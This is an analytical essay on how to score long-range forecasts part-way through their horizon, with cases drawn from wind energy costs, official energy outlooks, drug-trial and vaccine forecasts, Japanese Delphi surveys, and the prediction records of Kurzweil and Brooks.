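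Turbine size is a milestone that depends less on interest rates. By 2019, 31% of the way through the forecast period, onshore and offshore turbines had grown by 44% to 48% of the amount that experts expected by 2030, about one and a half times the forecast pace. New US turbines averaged 3.5 megawatts in 2024 (Wiser, Millstein and colleagues, 2025, *Land-Based Wind Energy Technology Data Update*), above the 3.25 megawatts that the 2015 experts had expected in North America in 2030.

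| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 2014 | 2019 |
| Median fall in cost, first date | 24–30% by 2030 | 17–35% by 2035 |
| Median fall in cost by 2050 | 35–41% | 37–49% |
| Low-cost case, first date | Over 40% by 2030 | 38–53% by 2035 |
| Typical onshore turbine | 3.25 MW by 2030 (North America) | 5.5 MW by 2035 |
| Typical offshore turbine | 11 MW by 2030 (Europe) | 17 MW by 2035 |

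The 2020 group expected roughly the same percentage falls in cost as the 2015 group, but from a much lower starting point. Their forecast costs for 2050 were therefore 43% to 54% lower across onshore turbines, turbines fixed to the seabed and floating turbines. They did not assume that the recent pace would last. Their 2050 forecast for floating turbines was 45% lower, although nobody had yet built a floating wind farm at full commercial scale, so that revision must have come largely from progress in other kinds of wind power.

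### What has happened since 2019

In the United States, the experts' refusal to extrapolate looks wise so far. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) put the cost of onshore wind there at about $35 per megawatt-hour when the second survey came out, or roughly $43 in 2024 dollars. Wiser and colleagues (2025) put the cost for plants built in 2023 and 2024 at between $40 in Texas and $67 in New York. Even if every new plant had matched those in Texas, the national average would have fallen by only about 7%, and it probably rose. Wiser told Berkeley Lab (2024) that US wind prices had "drifted higher in recent years". Prices offered in new contracts rose by nearly 24% in the year to early 2026, Windtech International reports, though contract prices also reflect demand.

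If US costs stay near their 2019 level until 2030, the 2015 experts will have been about right on the size of the US fall and wrong only on its timing. The 2020 group would then look too optimistic. Its North American members expected onshore costs to fall by 26% between 2019 and 2035, according to *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy* (2021), the slides that accompany the 2020 survey.

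The forecasters' grade against worldwide costs depends on the data source. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency, puts the average cost of new plants at $33 for onshore wind and $78 for offshore. The research firm BloombergNEF's 2026 benchmarks are $40 and $100. China built about three quarters of the world's new wind capacity in 2025, and excluding China would raise the agency's onshore average to $51. Of the 97 experts who answered on onshore wind in 2020, 85 were forecasting for Europe or North America, so a global average would test most of them on a market they weren't forecasting.

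Over the first five years, the more accurate of the 2015 experts tended to have broad rather than specialized knowledge, to expect lower costs and to leave a wider gap between their median and low cases. The type of organization they worked for made no difference. Their optimism is weak evidence of skill because costs fell so fast that any optimist would have scored well, and because the more optimistic group in the 2022 tournament did worse on hydrogen.

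### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. Applied to cost, the rule is

C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b),

where x is the total number of units ever made and C₀ is the cost when that total was x₀. The fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the *learning rate*. A rival rule, a general form of Moore's law, ignores output and lets cost fall by a fixed percentage each year. The two give the same forecast if output grows at a steady rate.

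The long-run learning rate for onshore wind had been 10% to 20%. World capacity grew by about three quarters of a doubling between 2014 and 2019, so Wright's law implied that costs would fall by 8% to 15%, at most half the actual fall. The experts' median forecasts matched the long-run learning rate, so Wright's law would here have done no better than they did.

Suppose a device costs $100, its learning rate is 20%, and total output doubles every two years. Output doubles five times in ten years, so the forecast cost is $100 × 0.8⁵, or about $33. Like any forecast from Wright's law, this one assumes a path for future output, here that it keeps doubling every two years.

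A single figure gives a grader nothing to judge an error against. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how uncertain such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year. If a typical shock has size K, the trend comes from m years of data, and the forecast looks τ years ahead, then in the simplest version the variance of the forecast error is

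K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term covers future shocks. The second covers the chance that the forecaster has mismeasured the trend, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong slope causes larger errors further ahead.

For the $100 device, suppose K is 10% and m is 20 years of data. The standard deviation of the log cost after ten years is then 0.1 × √15, or about 0.39, which gives an 80% chance that the cost will be between $20 and $54. With only five years of data, the 80% range widens to $16–$66.

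A grader can easily check the forecast part-way. Its median cost for the device after four years is $64, and it gives a cost of $50 or less about a 13% chance. An actual cost of $50 would be mild evidence that the trend has changed, but no reason to discard the method.

### Grading a method on the past

Hindcasting tests whether outcomes fall within ranges like these as often as they should. Farmer and Lafond picked a past year, forecast the following years using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They repeated this for many starting years and more than fifty technologies. They then divided each error by the size expected from the formula, so that an error in a one-year forecast for one technology could be compared with an error in a fifteen-year forecast for another. The scaled errors followed much the same distribution for all the technologies.

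A method tested on past data already has thousands of resolved forecasts when somebody uses it to forecast 2045. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law this way on 51 products and found that it worked reasonably well. Way et al. (2022) used these methods to forecast the cost of the world's energy system, and concluded that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would probably save trillions of dollars, even without counting climate damage.

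That early grade should count for somewhat less because thousands of hindcasts contain far fewer independent tests. Hindcasts from neighboring years overlap, as in the Simon–Ehrlich bets, and one oil shock can affect many technologies at once. The researchers also chose their formula after the events it forecasts. The most serious problem is that long price records exist mainly for things that companies kept making for decades, so a technology that stalled early is less likely to appear in the data.

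### Experts against formulas

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert and model-based forecasts with actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies with existing expert surveys. They made the model-based forecasts with Wright's and Moore's laws from various past years, using only earlier data.

The formulas captured the 2019 costs within their ranges more often than the experts did, and the formulas' medians were closer. Better coverage alone would prove little, since a forecaster can capture any outcome by giving a wide enough range, and the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models in forecasts for 2030. But widening a range doesn't bring its median closer to the truth, so the closer medians are evidence for the formulas.

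Every method still underestimated progress in almost every technology. The researchers warn that they studied one period and a group of related technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research center CMCC. The six results are therefore weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

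The experts' caution may be partly social. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Reciprocal scoring could reinforce that caution.

### Official outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* each year. In the 2009 edition's main scenario, solar capacity reached 244 gigawatts in 2030. Actual capacity passed that level in 2016 and, by Dardour and colleagues' count, reached 2,392 gigawatts by the end of 2025. For years, later editions raised the projected total but showed yearly additions staying roughly level, while actual additions kept rising.

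The IEA replies that its scenarios show where a given set of policies would lead and are not predictions. The 2009 scenario assumed that governments would adopt no new policies. On the IEA's reading, the scenario is a conditional forecast whose condition failed, so a scorer should cancel it.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain the whole error. In 2010 the IEA also published a solar roadmap that assumed strong government support, and it still put solar capacity at only about 3,000 gigawatts in 2050. The world added 511 gigawatts in 2025. At that pace, total capacity will pass 3,000 gigawatts in early 2027.

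The agency's upward revisions also look like the predictable drift of a forecaster who updates too slowly. Such drift is legitimate if each edition assumes fixed policy and governments then add more support. But in that case, anyone using the scenario to plan power lines should first have adjusted its projection for the support they expected governments to add.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes retrospective reviews that compare its old projections with the outcomes, which few forecasters do. Its projections of total energy use have been much more accurate than its projections of oil and gas prices. In the mid-2000s it projected that imports would supply roughly a quarter of US natural gas by 2025. Net imports were still close to their peak in 2007, so a check then would have found little wrong. Shale drilling then expanded rapidly, and by 2017 the country was a net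 exporter.

The EIA's main projections also assume current law. In 2016 it defended its low figures for wind and solar partly by pointing out that Congress had kept renewing expiring tax credits. An analyst could test that defense by rerunning the old model with the tax credits Congress actually passed, and would then attribute any remaining error to the forecasters. In 2020 the wind experts expected lower onshore costs than either agency did, so data for 2030 will allow a direct comparison.

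### Technologies that fell short

Always predicting faster progress than forecasters do would fail for some technologies, as the IEA's own roadmaps show. In 2009, a year before its solar roadmap, the IEA set out a path for carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and stores it underground. Under that plan, 100 large projects would store about 300 million tonnes a year by 2020. Actual capacity in 2020 was about 40 million tonnes a year, or 13% of the plan.

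Nuclear power fell further short of its forecast. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected capacity to grow from about 60 gigawatts to about 4,450 by 2000. The table assumes the forecast meant steady growth.

| Year | Steady path to the forecast (gigawatts) | Actual (gigawatts) | Share of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 160 | 135 | 84% |
| 1985 | 370 | 245 | 66% |
| 1990 | 850 | 320 | 38% |
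| 2000 | 4,450 | 350 | 8% |

After six years the forecast looked only a little high, because reactors take so long to build that those opening in 1980 had been ordered around 1970. New orders would have been a much better milestone. US utilities later cancelled nearly every reactor they ordered in the second half of the 1970s.

In 2006 the governments building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, expected it to start up in 2016. The plan announced in 2024 has research beginning in 2034, so after 18 years the start was still ten years away.

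Smaller disappointments are common too. According to Dardour and colleagues, electricity from new hydropower plants cost 41% more in 2025 than in 2010, and geothermal electricity cost 53% more. The 2015 experts expected the cost of floating wind farms to fall sharply during the 2020s. Only 211 megawatts had been installed worldwide when Angliviel de La Beaumelle, Tehranchi and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists for *Floating offshore wind on the U.S. West Coast* (2025). The specialists thought California would miss its target of 2,000 to 5,000 megawatts by 2030 but could reach it by 2035.

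Factories make solar panels and batteries by the million, while companies build reactors and carbon capture plants as large projects, a few at a time. That difference may explain much of the pattern, and Meng and colleagues' formulas forecast lower costs for technologies made of small, repeated units. But this explanation is partly hindsight, since offshore wind farms are also huge projects and their costs fell faster than experts expected. A scorer needs questions about reactors and carbon capture, as well as solar and wind, to distinguish a forecaster who knows which technologies will improve from one who is optimistic about all of them.

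## How have long-range forecasts of biotechnology held up part-way?

Medicine already has standard milestones, whereas a scorer of energy forecasts has to choose them and can choose badly, for example by counting reactors in operation rather than reactors on order. A new treatment goes through phase 1, a small trial mainly about safety, then phase 2, which looks for signs that it works, and phase 3, a large test of whether it does. A regulator then decides whether to approve it. The sequence often takes about ten years. Thousands of treatments have gone through it, so every step has a base rate, the share of similar treatments that got past it.

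### Scoring a therapy phase by phase

A drug's chance of approval is the product of its chances of passing each step. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an industry analysis of 7,455 drug programs between 2006 and 2015 that put the chance of approval at 9.6%. Phase 2 stopped the most candidates, with only 30.7% going on to phase 3.

*Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* uses figures from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database. A cell or gene therapy has a 10.8% chance of approval in phase 1, 16.0% in phase 2 and 44.1% in phase 3. Dividing each figure by the next gives a 67.5% chance of passing phase 1 and a 36.3% chance of passing phase 2. The 44.1% covers both passing phase 3 and winning regulatory approval.

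Suppose Ana and Ben are forecasting a gene therapy that is about to enter phase 1. Ben uses the base rates. Ana likes the science and estimates the chances of passing the three steps to approval at 80%, 60% and 70%, which makes her overall chance of approval 33.6%.

| What happens | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in phase 1 | 20% | 32.5% | Ben, 1.6 to 1 |
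| Fails in phase 2 | 32% | 43% | Ben, 1.3 to 1 |
| Fails in phase 3 or at the regulator | 14.4% | 13.7% | Ana, 1.05 to 1 |
| Approved | 33.6% | 10.8% | Ana, 3.1 to 1 |

The forecasts for phases 2 and 3 are conditional, so the scorer cancels each one if the therapy never reaches that phase. If Ana is this hopeful about every therapy and the base rates are right, the evidence will favor Ben by 10 to 1 after about 15 independent therapies. A scorer who uses only phases 1 and 2 needs about 19 therapies to reach the same ratio, so more than three quarters of the evidence arrives before any phase 3 result.

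Scorers should name the base rate in advance, because base rates vary by disease and by study, and a forecaster could do better than one and worse than another. In the industry analysis, psychiatric drugs had a 6.2% chance of approval, well below the average. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used data on more than 21,000 compounds and put the figure for cancer drugs at 3.4%, compared with 5.1% in earlier work.

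Base rates also have to allow for treatments still in testing. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* followed up 113 early trials of combination treatments. Two combinations (1.8%) had won approval, but the estimated approval rate was 12.4% after allowing for those that might still succeed. With so few approvals, the uncertainty range for that estimate was 0% to 25.5%.

### Forecasts by the people who run the trials

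Jonathan Kimmelman's research group at McGill University has tested how well experts forecast the outcomes of clinical trials. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of newly registered trials for the probabilities that their own trial would achieve its main result, recruit as many patients as planned and finish on time. Of 4,443 leaders, 740 answered. The table compares their Brier scores (lower is better) with those from always forecasting 50% and from always forecasting the historical base rate.

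| | Main result | Recruitment | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known answer | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Leaders' average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| How often it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Leaders' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Historical base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The leaders knew something about the science. In about 76% of pairs of one successful and one failed trial, the successful trial had the higher forecast, but overconfidence cancelled out this advantage. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that poor calibration added 0.064 to the score for the main result, so a perfect correction would have lowered the score to about 0.19. The same correction to the forecasts of finishing on time would give about 0.11, hardly better than the 0.12 from forecasting 13.4% for every trial. A funder could therefore learn something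 from a trial leader's forecast of the main result, after lowering it to allow for overconfidence, but almost nothing from the forecast of finishing on time.

The 104 main results were the first to come in. Researchers tend to report good results sooner, so the final success rate may be lower and the leaders may have been more overoptimistic than they appear here.

Forecasting other people's trials is no easier. In an earlier study by the same group, 137 oncologists each forecast five cancer trials in their own specialty. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than always saying 50%. Combining their forecasts brought the score down to 0.25. Unlike the trial leaders, the oncologists weren't too hopeful overall. They expected about a third of the trials to succeed, and 40% did, but they could barely tell which trials would succeed.

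### When would a COVID-19 vaccine arrive?

Vaccine experts in mid-2020 were too pessimistic about how soon the public could get a COVID-19 vaccine. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer et al., 2022), another study from Kimmelman's group, used forecasts that 28 experts made between June 23 and July 5, 2020, when three vaccines were already in phase 3. The median expert expected the general public in the US or Canada to be able to get a vaccine in September or October 2021.

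Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on November 9, 2020, according to the timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. Regulators around the world had authorized nine vaccines by the end of that year, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines*, and every American adult was eligible for vaccination by April 19, 2021. The experts had expected a wait of about 15 months, but the actual wait was less than ten months.

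Other forecasts from that year were no bolder. In May 2020, Anthony Fauci, then the US government's leading infectious disease expert, hoped for a vaccine within one or two years. The first US authorization came seven months later. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* surveyed more than 1,000 virus researchers, also in May, and most thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months. The paper called this very optimistic, because a new vaccine usually takes ten years and even the first Ebola vaccine took five. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, a 2020 survey of doctors, 23.2% expected that no useful vaccine would ever arrive.

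The experts' forecasts were much shorter than the ten-year base rate, but still too long. That rate came from companies that usually finish one phase before paying for the next. In 2020, governments paid manufacturers to overlap the phases and make doses before the results were in. A base rate is a poor guide when the process behind it changes, as it can in an emergency. But all these forecasts concern the same event, so they are weak evidence that experts are generally too slow to adjust.

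Kane and colleagues also surveyed about 1,000 members of the public in each country. Their median dates, August 2021 in the US and September in Canada, were no worse than the experts'. The public gave a 55% chance that the first large trial would fail, while the experts gave 40%. The trial succeeded, so the experts did better, having given success 1.3 times the probability the public did. Both groups also gave a probability that the first widely used vaccine would later receive the US regulator's most serious safety warning. The published description gives no end date for that question, so it can never resolve as "no".

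### Cheap genomes and slow medicine

The Human Genome Project reached its key milestone, a draft of the human DNA sequence, in 2001, sooner than almost anyone expected. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, $7,700 in January 2012 and $500 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, as in Moore's law, it would still have been about $2.7 million in early 2012.

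The medical forecasts of the time did less well. Every five years or so, the Japanese government asks experts when particular advances will happen. *第７回技術予測調査（抜粋）* (2001), an extract from the seventh survey by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, gives 2012 as the year when doctors would widely use quick, cheap sequencing of a patient's whole genome in diagnosis and tailored treatment. The experts expected genome-based diagnosis and treatment of cancer and other intractable diseases to be in practical use by 2014.

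The forecast predicted the price of sequencing and its use in diagnosis and in choosing treatment, and a grader needs to score each of the three separately. In 2012, sequencing was thousands of times cheaper than in 2001, but most patients had never had their genome read. A grader who looked only at price that year would have thought the forecast nearly right.

In 2001, Francis Collins, who led the American part of the Human Genome Project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted genetic tests for up to a dozen common conditions by 2010, and gene-based drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure by 2020. In 2010, Collins called the project's effects on clinical medicine modest. The forecasts came closest for cancer, where doctors now match some drugs to the mutations in a patient's tumor.

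In terms of the bridge equation, the forecasters were too cautious about the milestone and too confident about what would follow. Cheap sequencing showed that common diseases usually involve hundreds of genetic variants, each with a small effect, so drug companies had few obvious targets. Any resulting drug still had to go through the three phases of clinical trials, which cheaper sequencing did little to shorten.

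### Gene therapy

In September 1990, American doctors gave a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune disorder working copies of the gene she lacked. In the Japanese survey of 1992, the experts' median forecast was that gene therapy would become practical for many inherited diseases in 2016.

Eighteen-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999, and by 2000 regulators in the US and Europe had not approved a single gene therapy. Even so, a censored score would have penalized the 1992 forecast only slightly. If we treat the forecast as a steady yearly chance with a median of 24 years, it gave a 79% chance that nothing would happen in the first eight years. A skeptic who was certain that nothing would happen by 2000 would have led it by only 1.26 to 1, while an enthusiast whose median was five years would have trailed it by 2.4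 to 1.

Gelsinger's death was also weaker evidence about the whole field than about one therapy. At the 10.8% base rate, ten independent therapies entering phase 1 have a 68% chance of at least one approval. But many early trials used similar modified viruses to carry the genes, so a safety problem in one could affect several others.

Approvals of gene therapies for inherited diseases came late, and then in a cluster. Europe approved one for a rare fat-processing disorder in 2012 and one for an immune disorder in 2016. The US approved its first, for a form of blindness, in December 2017. Treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, hemophilia and sickle cell disease followed between 2019 and 2023. If "many" diseases means five with a therapy approved in either market, the 1992 forecast came true in 2019, and if it means ten, in 2022. An error of three to six years is good for a 24-year forecast,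 and nobody could have known from the state of the field in 2000 that it would be this accurate.

The Japanese evaluators were less careful in their official grade. In late 2009, before either market had approved any gene therapy, they marked the 1992 forecast "partially realized", more than five years early.

### Fifty years of Japanese surveys

The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. They have run since 1971 and cover about the next 30 years. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that twelve expert panels graded the first five surveys and found that about 70% of the topics had come true fully or in part.

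A panel could rate a topic "partially realized" if some of it had happened, or if it had come true from some points of view but not others. The panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual one, since many topics had no clear date of arrival, so an advance that came ten years late could get the same mark as one that came on time.

未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, gives the marks roughly 20 years after each survey.

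| Survey | Graded in | Fully realized | Partly | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The combined share stayed near 70% after 1977, while the share fully realized halved. The experts didn't necessarily get worse, because later panels had harder questions. Short-term topics made up 24% of the first survey and under 2% of the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about a technology coming into widespread use, which are hard to judge and often rated "partly" realized.

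未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) extended the grading to the surveys of 1997 and 2001, along with leftover topics from 1992. Staff first looked for press releases and news reports, then asked a network of experts about the unclear cases, and panels made the final decisions. Of the 1,596 topics, about 70% were again fully or partly realized. A topic now counted as partly realized if some of several listed items had happened, if its definition was unclear but it had happened to some degree, or if part of it had happened.

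Yokoo reports that life science and medicine did relatively well if partly realized topics count. In the 1992 survey, 46 life-science topics had forecast dates after 2010, and panels marked 29 of them (63%) as fully or partly realized by the end of 2009. Yokoo concludes that experts may too readily assume that biology takes a long time. That is possible, but generous grading would produce the same figures. Yokoo lists 13 topics from all fields that arrived more than five years early. Nine are in life science or health, and all 13 were marked only partly realized. One is artificial intelligence that mimics thought processes in the brain, which was forecast for 2017 and marked "partially realized" in 2009.

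Experts more clearly underestimated the pace of cloning research. Just before February 1997, they predicted that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, cloned in this way, that same month. A survey's median answer will miss such breakthroughs even if a few respondents see them coming.

The opposite happened with forecasts for preventing cancer from spreading. The wording of the question changed a little between surveys, and some surveys included it under both life science and medicine, which produced two dates.

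| Survey | Forecast date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| 2010 | 2023 (method), 2032 (general use) | 13 or 22 |

A forecaster who believes an event is equally likely each year will always predict the same wait, so a date that stays about 16 years away doesn't by itself show a failure to learn. How long the wait has lasted is a better test. In 2026, 49 years after the 1977 forecast, doctors still have no general way to stop cancers spreading. A steady yearly chance with a median wait of 16 years implies only a 12% chance of waiting that long. A median of 100 years implies a 71% chance, so the evidence now favors that forecast by about 6 to 1.

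## How do vague predictions earn good marks, and what prevents it?

Individual futurists often report success rates that match or exceed the Japanese surveys' 70%. Such a rate means little unless we know how bold the predictions were and how loosely the grader interpreted them.

### What a hit rate leaves out

Suppose Ana gives a 100% chance to something that everyone else puts at 95%. If it happens, her log score beats theirs by ln(1/0.95), or 0.05. Ben gives a 60% chance to something that everyone else puts at 10%. He gains ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, on the others if it happens, and loses ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, if it doesn't. If both events happen, a plain hit rate counts one hit for each forecaster, although Ben's gain is about 35 times Ana's.

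| Ten independent predictions | Hit rate | Total gain on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Certain claims that others put at 95%, all true | 100% | 0.5 |
| 60% forecasts of things others put at 10%, six true | 60% | 7.5 |
| 60% forecasts of things others put at 10%, three true | 30% | −0.3 |

Vague wording lets a safe prediction pass for a bold one. Suppose Ana gives a 60% chance that a new device will be "in common use" within ten years. There is a 10% chance that half of households will own one by then, and an 85% chance that at least a few firms will. If the grader requires half of households, Ana's expected log score (using natural logs) is 0.55 lower than that of people who said 10%. If the grader accepts a few firms but still compares her with people who said 10%, her expected score is 1.40 higher than theirs. But those people would have given the easier event 85%, and compared with that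 forecast, her expected score is about 0.15 lower. A grader who accepts a loose reading therefore has to compare the forecast with the probability others would have given that reading.

### Ray Kurzweil's 86%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with many predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of them and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. The first two groups make up 86%. In 2026, a newsletter post still used the figure in its title, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*.

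Other people graded the same book much lower. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the book into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. In 2020 Armstrong did the same with the book's predictions for 2019.

| Graders | Predictions for | Statements | True or nearly | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
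| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second volunteer group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | About 66% |

The number of predictions in the book was unsettled, and how a grader divides the text can change the hit rate. The book said that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives a 50% hit rate for a prediction whose only bold part failed. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, because if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, one mistake is counted four times.

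The volunteers often disagreed. On the 2019 statements, the standard deviation of their grades averaged 0.97 on the five-point scale, where 0 means complete agreement and 2 means that half said "true" and half said "false". They agreed completely on only five statements, and marked all five false. They also knew whose predictions they were grading, and most came from one online community, so they may have graded more harshly than other readers would.

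Loose readings explain much of the gap between Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers'. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. He marked this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this "essentially correct" after counting the printer on a person's desk and noting that chips would soon contain several processors.

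IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, suggests a way to check generous readings. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be very small and built into clothes and surroundings. Counting smartphones and tablets as a success would mean the prediction had come true before he made it, because smartphones and pocket computers were already on sale in 2002. A grader can apply the same test to any generous reading and give no credit if, on that reading, the prediction was already true when it was made.

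Kurzweil defends his record by saying that critics pick out his failures, and he mentions one who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones from the whole book. That is a fair complaint about some critics, but Armstrong's volunteers graded the complete list of predictions.

Kurzweil also argues that a forecast that misses by a few years can still be far better than its rivals. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a human. If a computer first passes in 2033, Kurzweil will lose, but he says his vision would still be "essentially correct" because Kapor's doubts imply that it would take centuries, if it happened at all. This is a good argument for scoring dates by distance. With a first pass in 2033, the CRPS would give an error of four years to a forecaster who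 was certain of 2029 and 196 years to one who was certain of 2229.

Kurzweil counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" that had not come true by October 2010, because he expected them to within a couple of years. This is a poor argument for adding near misses to a hit rate, since it uses new forecasts to grade old ones. His bet on the Turing test has a firm deadline, and its published rules, *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), leave the detailed procedures to a committee.

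### Rodney Brooks and "no earlier than"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a much stricter record. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. The eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), still used the original wording. In summer 2026, he retired the long tables because few dates remained, but promised to report on each remaining prediction when its date comes up (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

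Most of the 50 or so dates in Brooks's tables are marked "no earlier than". Together with those marked "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050, they make up about four in five. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the event happens before 2028. If it hasn't happened by then, the prediction stays right even if the event never happens. Brooks now calls his predictions of people on Mars no earlier than 2032 and a permanent colony no earlier than 2036 "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark both "not wrong".

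A prediction that something won't happen by a certain date is informative when other people expect it sooner. If Brooks was 95% sure that something wouldn't happen by 2028 and he turns out to be right, his log score will be 0.64 higher than that of a rival who gave it an even chance, but only 0.05 higher than that of a rival who was 90% sure it wouldn't happen. In 2018 companies were promising driverless taxis soon, so Brooks's caution about them was informative. But neither Brooks nor the companies gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much better his forecast was.

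Brooks paired some "no earlier than" dates with a "by" date, so a prediction could fail if the event came too early or too late. Brooks predicted that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. The "no earlier than" date was right, but the "by" date was wrong because one of the two companies in the business was building new vehicles and the other, Blue Origin, announced a two-year pause in its flights in January 2026. With only the "no earlier than" date, the prediction would have looked like a complete success.

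In the summer 2026 post, Brooks marked seven predictions before their dates arrived.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's reason for deciding early |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo, the leading company, planned to reach ten cities in 2026 |
| A major city keeps human-driven cars out of a sizable area | Not before 2027 | Almost no city had considered it |
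| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| Robots carry packages from a vehicle into a house | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | Not before 2027 | Few private flights, and none to the space station in 2026 |
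| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | By 2026 | Both companies had stopped flying |

The first six count as correct and the last as too optimistic. Like Kurzweil, Brooks used new forecasts to grade old ones, but Brooks's new forecasts were much safer. The early mark would have been wrong only if electric cars had more than tripled their market share within months.

Brooks also changed or reinterpreted some definitions, not always in his favor. "Driverless" originally meant that no human was involved in the driving, but for the 50-city prediction he now accepts services like Waymo's, whose cars can ask remote staff for help. This makes the event easier to achieve, so his prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is more likely to be wrong.

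In other cases, the stricter meaning keeps a forecast from being marked wrong. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked before 2032. Waymo appears to offer this already. Since January 2025, Brooks has used a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the predicted one but fall short of the original promise. His main example is Waymo's reliance on remote staff and gig workers. The orbital flights are another doubtful case. Axiom flew paying passengers to the International Space Station once a year from 2022 to 2025, which some people would call regular, but Brooks discounts these flights because most of the passengers were government astronauts.

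Vagueness also helped Brooks, who predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks counts large language models as a hit, but admits to having had no idea that they would be the next big thing and calls the date lucky. Language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader could mark the prediction wrong.

These disputes are possible only because Brooks wrote down dates and did not change the text afterward, so anyone can grade the same tables differently.

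### Are futurists' records fine or terrible?

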